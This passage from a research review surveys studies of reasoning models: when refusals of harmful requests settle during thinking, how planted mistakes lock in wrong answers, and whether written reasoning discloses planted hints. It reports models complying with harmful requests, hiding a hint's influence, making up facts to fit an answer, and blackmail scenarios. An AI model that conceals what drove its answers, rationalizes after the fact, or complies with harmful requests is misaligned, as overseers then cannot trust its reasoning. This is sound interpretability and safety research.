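| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 22.5% | 48.8% |

Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests even though it could think first. Its early answer was often wrong and the thinking seldom corrected it, so settling early was not harmless here. The reply is therefore convincing for openly harmful requests but much less so for disguised ones, where the model has something to work out. Comparing how early the outcome settles on easy and hard requests would show how widely the reply holds.

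The reminder also shows that the early signal does not fix the decision. Five words at the start of Olmo's thinking lowered its compliance with harmful requests by 40 percentage points, but also more than doubled its refusals of harmless ones. The model became more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Other methods that Ri and colleagues tested, including several kinds of extra safety training, mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

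### Refusals that form during the thinking

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the thinking plays a larger role. They used 1,946 requests, including borderline ones, and sampled five blocks of thinking for each request and five replies from each block. In all four models they tested, replies to the same request varied much less when they followed the same block, which wouldn't happen if the outcome were fixed before the thinking began. For GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the thinking almost completely determined the outcome.

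Two of these models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, also appear in Ri and colleagues' study, and the findings are compatible. Both models refused many requests every time, whatever they wrote in their thinking, and a probe can predict those refusals from the start. Other requests led to refusal in some runs and compliance in others, depending on what the model wrote in its thinking.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 such requests per model. They kept the first sentence of the thinking, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write a new ending ten times from each point. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the course of the thinking. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on another model's written reasoning, the first sentence was often enough to settle the outcome.

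For one request, the researchers took several first sentences written by the smaller model, differing by only a few words, and ran the model 15 times from each. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, its responses averaged 0.00 after one sentence and 0.98 after another. A second model trained on the same teacher's reasoning responded similarly. Because the request stayed the same and the smaller model had written the sentences itself, this is a clear case of lock-in through text, without the usual concern that the supplied words are foreign to the model.

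Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests on which the thinking decided the outcome, so the result doesn't measure how common such cases are. They suggest that the smaller model may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

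Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written thinking supports a refusal. They steered the activations of the same small DeepSeek model to make it comply. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original thinking stayed in place, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. The rewritten thinking kept about half of the effect in the 94% case after the steering stopped, so the text could support a decision to comply as well as one to refuse.

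### Refusals that fail at the last moment

A model can also seem set to refuse for most of its thinking and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every point in the thinking of several reasoning models. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the thinking and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the reply. Better-trained models showed little or no drop.

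Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so something in the longer thinking contributed to compliance in these models.

They interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But a high score may mean only that the network has detected a harmful subject, because the probe's training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the models never decided to refuse, and the drop happens when the probe starts to reflect the coming reply instead of the topic. On either reading, a probe used in the middle of the thinking would have wrongly predicted refusals.

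## Editing and resampling the early steps of reasoning

Mathematics questions have right answers, whereas whether a model should refuse a request is often a matter of judgement. Researchers can therefore plant a mistake in a model's reasoning about a mathematics question and count how often the final answer is wrong.

### A finished solution with one wrong number

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used 60 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. They took correct solutions that two reasoning models had written after their thinking and removed the sentences that announced the answer. They then placed the rest at the start of a new block of thinking, either unchanged or with the answer off by 1 or 10. In one geometry problem, the altered text finds m = 100 and n = 13 but gives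 m + n as 103 instead of 113. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after the correct text | Accuracy after the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This is strong evidence for lock-in through text, since the question was the same and only a number had changed. In the geometry problem, adding 100 and 13 again would have exposed the mistake. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens in either case, so a lack of further reasoning doesn't explain the failure.

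Liao and colleagues conclude that the first step of reasoning matters most, but this experiment doesn't test that. They planted a complete solution, not a first step, and didn't try planting it later in the thinking for comparison.

Their other evidence about the first step is a correlation. They split the model's thinking wherever it wrote "Alternatively" and made it answer after the first part. When that early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Difficulty could explain some of the gap, because hard questions make both answers more likely to be wrong. The gap remained within three bands of difficulty, but those bands were wide. First steps in this sense can also be long, averaging 1,355 tokens in a benchmark that the same researchers built.

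That benchmark is a more natural test. Each of its 53 competition questions comes with a faulty first step that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote itself. Starting from the faulty step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points in seven of eight models. The eighth, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was the most accurate at 47.2% and was unaffected. These drops are small, especially since Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which neither of two smaller models recovered.

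One possible reason is that the models often failed these hard questions even without the faulty step, so they had less accuracy to lose. Another is that a faulty first step leaves most of the problem unsolved, so the model has to keep working and may run into a contradiction, whereas it has little reason to recheck a finished solution.

### Early, middle and late mistakes

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the position of a mistake affects the final answer. They started with questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, and others inserted a false claim or a misleading analogy. Over 21,238 continuations, the model reached a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when the altered step came a quarter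 of the way through, 27.4% when it came halfway, and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through.

Early mistakes seem to do more damage in these figures, but position may not be the only reason, because other things vary with it. After an early edit, the model has more steps left to write. The share of wrong answers rose from 19.7% when one or two of the original steps came after the edit to 41.0% when nine or more did. An early edit also leaves the model less correct work to build on, because the researchers deleted everything after the edit.

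Comparing only edits with three or four steps remaining removes the steady decline. The rates are then 29.4% for early edits, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. But this compares short chains with long ones. If three steps remain after an edit a quarter of the way through, the whole chain has about four steps, while if three remain after an edit at three quarters, it has about twelve. Short and long chains may come from different kinds of question, and Jia and Mu found that the high late figure came mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of position from those of chain length and question type.

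Task difficulty made a larger difference than position. The model answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a range of 37 points compared with 11 for position. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty, but they compared difficulty with the type of edit and left out position.

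The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, two human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

On GSM8K, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the planted mistake. It could probably work out the simpler steps again from the question. On harder tasks it has to rely on what it has written, as the limits on a single forward pass would suggest. A written mistake is therefore most likely to affect a model's answer when the model can't easily work out the right answer without the mistaken step.

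### Text the model would not have written

Jia and Mu point out that no model would write some of their planted sentences on its own, such as a claim that a wrong option is "clearly" the answer. Their percentages may therefore not apply to ordinary responses.

*Thought Branches* (2025) compared sentences planted in a model's reasoning with sentences the model wrote itself, in scenarios where it may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Planted sentences, whether written by hand or taken from other models, had almost no effect on how often it did so. Sentences that the model produced when restarted at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. Editing experiments may therefore underestimate how much a model's own sentences affect its behaviour. Sentences about self-preservation, however, had little effect whatever their origin.

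Liao and colleagues' altered solutions mostly avoid this problem, because the model wrote everything except the changed number. But it wrote that text as a summary for the reader, so the text was still unusual as the start of a block of thinking.

### The same mistake in the user's text and in the model's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the mistake the same and changed who appeared to have made it. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals, and the words "The answer is 3" come either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model points out the mistake and gives the right answer when the words are in the user's message, but ends its reply without a correction when they are in its own.

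Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − A(model) / A(user)

Tsui compared how often a model reaches the right answer when a mistake is in its own reply and when the same mistake is in the user's message. The model's blind spot is the percentage by which this rate is lower for mistakes in its own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's mistakes and 15% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on trivial questions, altered GSM8K solutions and flawed solutions from language models. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

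The comparison shows that the models could fix many of the mistakes they left uncorrected. But, as Tsui acknowledges, moving a mistake from the model's reply to the user's message also lets the model start a new turn. When the mistake is in the model's own reply, that reply may already look finished, and the most likely next token may be the one that ends it. Starting a new turn partway through harmful text also made models resume refusing. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from models stopping too soon rather than from commitment to the wrong answer.

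A second result fits this explanation. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after a mistake in its own reply rose from 57% to 90%.

The blind spot was also measured using planted mistakes. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own responses, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to correct those, but they may have been committed to the other mistakes or may not have known better. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on Tsui's finding to argue that models should review their work in a fresh session, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. If Tsui's figures for models' own mistakes are typical, a fresh session would catch only a small share of a model's mistakes.

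### A first answer the model can see

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues avoided the problem of the unfinished turn by always asking for the second answer in a new turn. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for its final answer. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

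On average, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer but, judging from the averages, changed a hidden one about 12% of the time.

The comparison with blank advice is the simplest case. The model sampled at a temperature of 1, so its first answer was partly a matter of chance, and seeing that answer gave it no new information about the city. Yet the model kept the answer every time and was more confident in it, although nothing in the prompt justified this. The partly random answer became fixed because the model could see it, which is lock-in through text.

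Kumaran and colleagues ran three further tests to find out why. The first checked whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own correct answer. It was evidently still using the question, and a visible answer influences it less when the question is easy.

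The second experiment tested whether the model gives more weight to text in its context than to what it remembers from training. It used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed nothing from memory. The model's attachment to its answer was about as strong as before. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% when the answer was hidden.

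In the third test, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model, and the effect disappeared. The model departed from its first answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't. The visible answer was the same as before, so the model's tendency to keep it depends not only on its presence in the text but also on whose answer the model takes it to be.

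The attachment was easy to overcome, however. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.8, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the model should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A move of that size would take the probability from 0.8 to 0.37, and the model would switch. It gave too much weight to disagreement even when its answer was visible. A model can therefore hold on to its first answer for no good reason and still give it up too readily when someone objects.

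### Restarting from every point

Resampling, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used on refusals, tests the influence of words without inserting outside text. The model writes many new endings from each point in a finished response, and researchers record the share of endings that reach each final answer. They plot these shares against the position in the response, with one line for each possible answer. The lines stay flat across words that made no difference to the outcome and jump suddenly at a word that did.

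Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for every token of GPT-3.5's responses. They also tried each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%. If o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers when the model writes token w at position t, the distribution at that position is

o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w)

where p(w) is the model's probability for w and the sum runs over the tokens tried. With 30 endings for each token, a single response took about a million tokens to analyse. They call a token a forking token if exchanging it for another likely one leads to very different outcomes.

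In one example, the question depends on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome at first. At token 34 the model instead named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on nearly all the endings gave her as the answer. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin" at that point, the outcomes were completely different.

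Some forking tokens were less obvious. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption".

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for abrupt shifts on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt shift |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 0% |
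| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| GSM8K word problems | 27% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

In most responses without a shift, one answer was ahead throughout. On GSM8K, AQuA and HotpotQA, most shifts came in the middle. AQuA, MMLU and the letter task also had many near the end, in some cases where the model first stated its answer. The letter task had the most shifts near the start. So the outcome often didn't change abruptly, and when it did, the shift usually came well after the opening.

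Bigelow and colleagues' result is limited evidence about opening verdicts. They told the model to reason before answering, so we wouldn't expect its responses to open with a verdict. Their test also looks for shifts by comparing the stretch before a token with the stretch after it. Almost nothing comes before the first token, so the test could easily miss a shift there.

They also estimated the chance that a response reaches its end without the model drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Taken literally, this means most responses pass at least one point where another likely word would have led to a different result. But the estimate combines many small probabilities, each based on only 30 endings. It is just 20% for the coin task, even though no response there shifted abruptly, so it's hard to know how far to trust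 it.

### Which sentences change the outcome

Resampling whole sentences is more practical for long blocks of thinking. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to difficult mathematics questions. The responses averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers had the model generate 100 new endings from the start of each sentence. They scored each sentence by the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers when the model kept it and the distribution when the model wrote something with a different meaning instead.

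Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, scored highest. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but scored lower. This makes sense if a calculation follows almost automatically once the model has chosen a method.

One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It then calculated 419,430, which has 19 bits, identified the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its work and explained why 20 was wrong.

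An early wrong answer didn't fix the conclusion here. Forced answering would have missed the turning point. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer right after sentence 13, it still got the question wrong, because it had chosen a better method but not yet carried it out.

The researchers chose questions that the model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, so that the outcome would be uncertain at the start. They also left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer. Their results show what kinds of sentence can change an undecided outcome, but they don't measure how often outcomes are undecided.

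### What makes a model backtrack

Whether a model goes back over its earlier work seems to depend heavily on training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training examples. In five ordinary sets, the typical example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median was 30 in one and 170 in the other.

Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, which cut its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical mistakes, probably because it had learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematics. Training on recoveries similarly helped models recover from forced harmful openings.

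Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, meaning that they handled their own mistakes about as well as the user's. They still failed to correct many of them. When given flawed solutions written by language models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 49% of the time, whether the mistake was presented as its own or the user's. Reasoning training can therefore remove the blind spot and still leave a model vulnerable to a convincing wrong solution, as in Liao and colleagues' experiment.

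Jia and Mu also found that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, resisted planted mistakes better. It reached wrong answers in 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the question set. But they altered only the steps that came after its thinking. The model may already have worked out the answer while thinking, which would make a later mistake easier to ignore.

### Do later solutions improve on the first?

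Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try other approaches. In *FoE* ("forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in the thinking with later ones. They tested five models on AIME questions from 2025 and on GPQA, and left out cases where both the first solution and the later ones were right.

With Qwen3-32B on AIME, 79.9% of the remaining cases stayed wrong, 13.0% went from right to wrong and 7.1% went from wrong to right. A wrong first solution was therefore followed by a right one only 8% of the time (7.1 / (7.1 + 79.9)). This was the highest rate among the ten combinations of model and question set, and the lowest was about 1%. In all ten, changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right.

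Jiang and colleagues describe the cases that went from right to wrong as a risk of up to 21.2%. This overstates the danger to a correct first solution, because the percentages exclude cases where everything was right. If those cases made up 60% of all responses, for example, the 13.0% for Qwen3-32B would mean that about 8% of correct first solutions led to a wrong one.

The low rate of repair isn't necessarily lock-in either, because the model may be unable to solve the questions it first got wrong. A test would compare the later solutions with fresh attempts at the same questions, which the model would write without seeing its first solution. If fresh attempts succeeded much more often than 8% of the time, seeing the first solution would be making the model less likely to answer correctly.

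Another of their tests depends less on whether the model can solve the question. They inserted a prompt at different points in Qwen3-8B's response, telling it that the early part of its thinking contained a mistake. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model properly corrected 67.1% of the mistakes. During later solutions, it properly corrected fewer than 5%. It left 31.1% alone, and in another 64.2% it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic.

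Some of this drop may come from selection, because the mistakes that survive into later solutions could be harder to fix. But the drop also fits the idea that a mistake becomes harder to undo as the model builds more text on it. Jia and Mu's experiment could not have detected this effect, because they deleted everything after the altered step.

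## Planted hints: does the written reasoning report what fixed the answer?

Another kind of experiment changes the question instead of the model's reasoning. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches its answer to that option, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes some of their hints as patterns in the position of the right answers and others as suggestions from an authority. The hints changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

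*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which answered A to a science question. When the prompt also contained a tag labelling B as correct, the model answered B and wrote an argument for B that never mentioned the tag. GPT-5-nano read the whole exchange, along with a description of how the hint worked, and still judged that the tag had not influenced the answer.

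The tag may have fixed the answer first, and the model may then have written an argument to fit. But the tag stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could also have changed the outcome of a close comparison between A and B near the end.

### How often reasoning models mention the hint

The best-known figures for reasoning models come from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six types of hint in MMLU and GPQA questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

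Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the answer moved to that option from a different one, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

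DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and the model may also have changed. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

Young scored the same responses with a second method, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows the share of influenced responses that each method counted as disclosing the hint.

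| Hint | Claude as judge | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least often. Claude's judgements support this, but by the second method, models disclose the professor's opinion most often. One likely reason is that the second method counts a key phrase as disclosure even if the model mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds.

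Some answers may also move to the hinted option by chance. Suppose a model switches to that option in 20% of runs with the hint, but would also switch to it in 2% of runs after any small change to the prompt. Then a tenth of the "influenced" answers were not caused by the hint, and reasoning that leaves it out is accurate in those cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

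Young also ran a rougher keyword count, which found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces but only 28.6% of their visible replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a reply that only summarises the case for an answer would also leave it out. Either way, someone who sees only the reply will usually miss the hint's influence.

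### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar effect without them. They asked models whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be "yes".

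One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

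Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They flagged a pair if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
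| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates for the reasoning models were already low. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which could explain some of the contradictions in the lower half of the table. Caution also lowers the rate in the last row. Claude failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of questions with the smaller thinking budget, compared with 6.5% with the larger one.

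Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the model is biased towards an answer and then produces reasons for it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on answered "yes" in all 25 runs when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* to 1999 but changed the other film's date to fit its answer. When asked for that date directly with thinking off, it replied that it didn't know.

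The model may have already settled on "yes" and made up a date to support it. Or the phrase "released later" may have made the model more likely to produce a later date, and it may then have reached its answer by comparing the two dates. In that case, the wording biased one step of the reasoning, and the answer depended on that step.

Differences in recall can't explain every pair. For the median model, 18% of flagged pairs used the same facts and differed only in the argument, as with the river and the salt flat. But choosing an argument is still a step within the reasoning, so these cases don't show that the answer came first either.

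Arcuschin and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations while the model read the prompt, to predict how often it answers "yes" to a given type of question. At the best layer and position they tried, the probe explained about two thirds of the variation across question types left out of training. This is some evidence that the model leans toward an answer before it starts writing, but the probe doesn't predict the answer to any single question.

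The same study found unsupported jumps in mathematics. One problem asks which whole numbers n give the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ positive whole-number solutions. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, mentioned a "careful examination" that it hadn't written out, and concluded correctly that only n = 1 works. When shown that step in a separate chat, the same model called it invalid. The written argument doesn't explain how the model got the right answer. The model might have guessed at that step or had the answer all along.

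### Detecting hint-driven answers from activations

If a hint settles the answer before the reasoning starts, a probe applied at that point should be able to predict whether the answer will follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested this on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with four sets of multiple-choice questions. They planted a hint for each option in turn. Sometimes the model switched to the hinted option, sometimes it kept a different answer, and sometimes the hint named the option it would have chosen anyway. The researchers used keywords to remove responses that mentioned an expert's suggestion or a metadata tag.

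Just before the reasoning began, their probes distinguished cases where the model would switch its answer from all other cases with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. When the comparison included only switches and cases where the hint matched the model's own answer, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

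As with the probes that predicted refusals, predicting a switch early doesn't show that the model's answer was already fixed. A hint is probably more likely to change the answer when the model is uncertain. A probe that detects this uncertainty would predict many switches even if the answer were not yet fixed.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. On MMLU questions with an expert's suggestion, the probes' accuracy for Qwen was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and returned to 95% near the end. High accuracy at the start is expected, because the model had just read the hint. The late rise suggests that the network draws on the hint again as it approaches the answer. It doesn't show that the model followed the hint, because probes at the end could usually identify the hinted option even when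 the model had rejected it.

### When does the hint act?

*Thought Branches* examined reasoning that had led to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers took longer and longer openings of this reasoning, placed each one after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish. Across 40 MMLU problems, the share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses the same method and explains that, because the new prompt has no hint, any shift towards the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text.

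Here the hint locks in the answer through the written reasoning. *Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The gradual rise doesn't rule out that the answer was fixed early, however. If it had been fixed as B from the start, the model's argument for B would still become more persuasive with each sentence. The experiment measures when the text is enough to lead the model to B without the hint, which may be long after the answer was fixed in the hinted run. A more direct test is to keep the hint in the prompt and remove the reasoning.

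Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took cases where a model had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and the rate reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the suggested option. Where the answer changed, the hint alone was not enough to produce the hinted answer, but in the remaining cases it was, as one would expect if the answer was fixed early.

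They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, x the plain question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the reasoning the model writes for each. Then, averaging over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. If adding the hint while keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If using the plain question with the reasoning from the hinted run raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

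When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect, through the reasoning, differed from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint was a metadata tag, and generally smaller when it was black squares. These results complicate an argument in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which takes Turpin and colleagues' results to refute the idea that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The essay treats the reasoning as roughly constant because the reasoning never mentions the hint. But reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can still favour a different option, and part of the hint's effect passes through it.

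Zaman and Srivastava's second argument, that responses often omit the hint merely because they are incomplete, is weaker. They sampled many responses per question and found that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on close to 90% of questions. For small models with the other two hints, this share barely rose with more samples, which they take as a sign of real unfaithfulness. But a model that mentions a hint in 13% of responses will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time, while a model that mentions it in 0.2% will do so only 3% of the time. Both patterns could therefore come from differences in how often models mention each hint. The automatic judge was also poor at identifying mentions, with a precision of 36%.

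Inferring early commitment from a model's failure to mention a hint has another problem. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. Answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning, the usual sign of post-hoc reasoning, occurred mostly where the belief was strong. If this holds generally, the questions on which models fail to report a hint's influence tend to be ones they had not already settled.

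Training can also change how often models report a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% by teaching models to report such influences. A model could learn to report these influences without changing when it reaches its answers.

### Reasoning written towards a supplied answer

In one setting, the answer certainly comes before the reasoning. Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they show a model each question with its answer and ask it to write the steps between them. They then train another model on these steps, and that model will have to reason without seeing the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly such reasoning depends on the supplied answer.

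Their simplest measure counts distinctive words that the reasoning shares with the answer. A second asks how much easier the answer becomes to predict once the reasoning is available. Good reasoning should make its answer easier to predict too, so a high score on that measure is ambiguous. The third follows the writing process, using entropy H, which measures uncertainty about the next token. For a question Q, answer A and reasoning R, it is the average over all positions of

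H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)

If the next word is equally likely to be either of two words when the model has no access to the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them becomes 90% likely when the model is given the answer, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and that position contributes 0.53 bits to the average. A high average means that the answer influences the model's choice of words even where the text doesn't reveal it.

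Peng and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters write reasoning for thousands of questions that people had put to chatbots. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning shared fewer words with the answer and so looked more independent of it, but by the third measure it depended on the answer more. They compare this to people who are told not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it.

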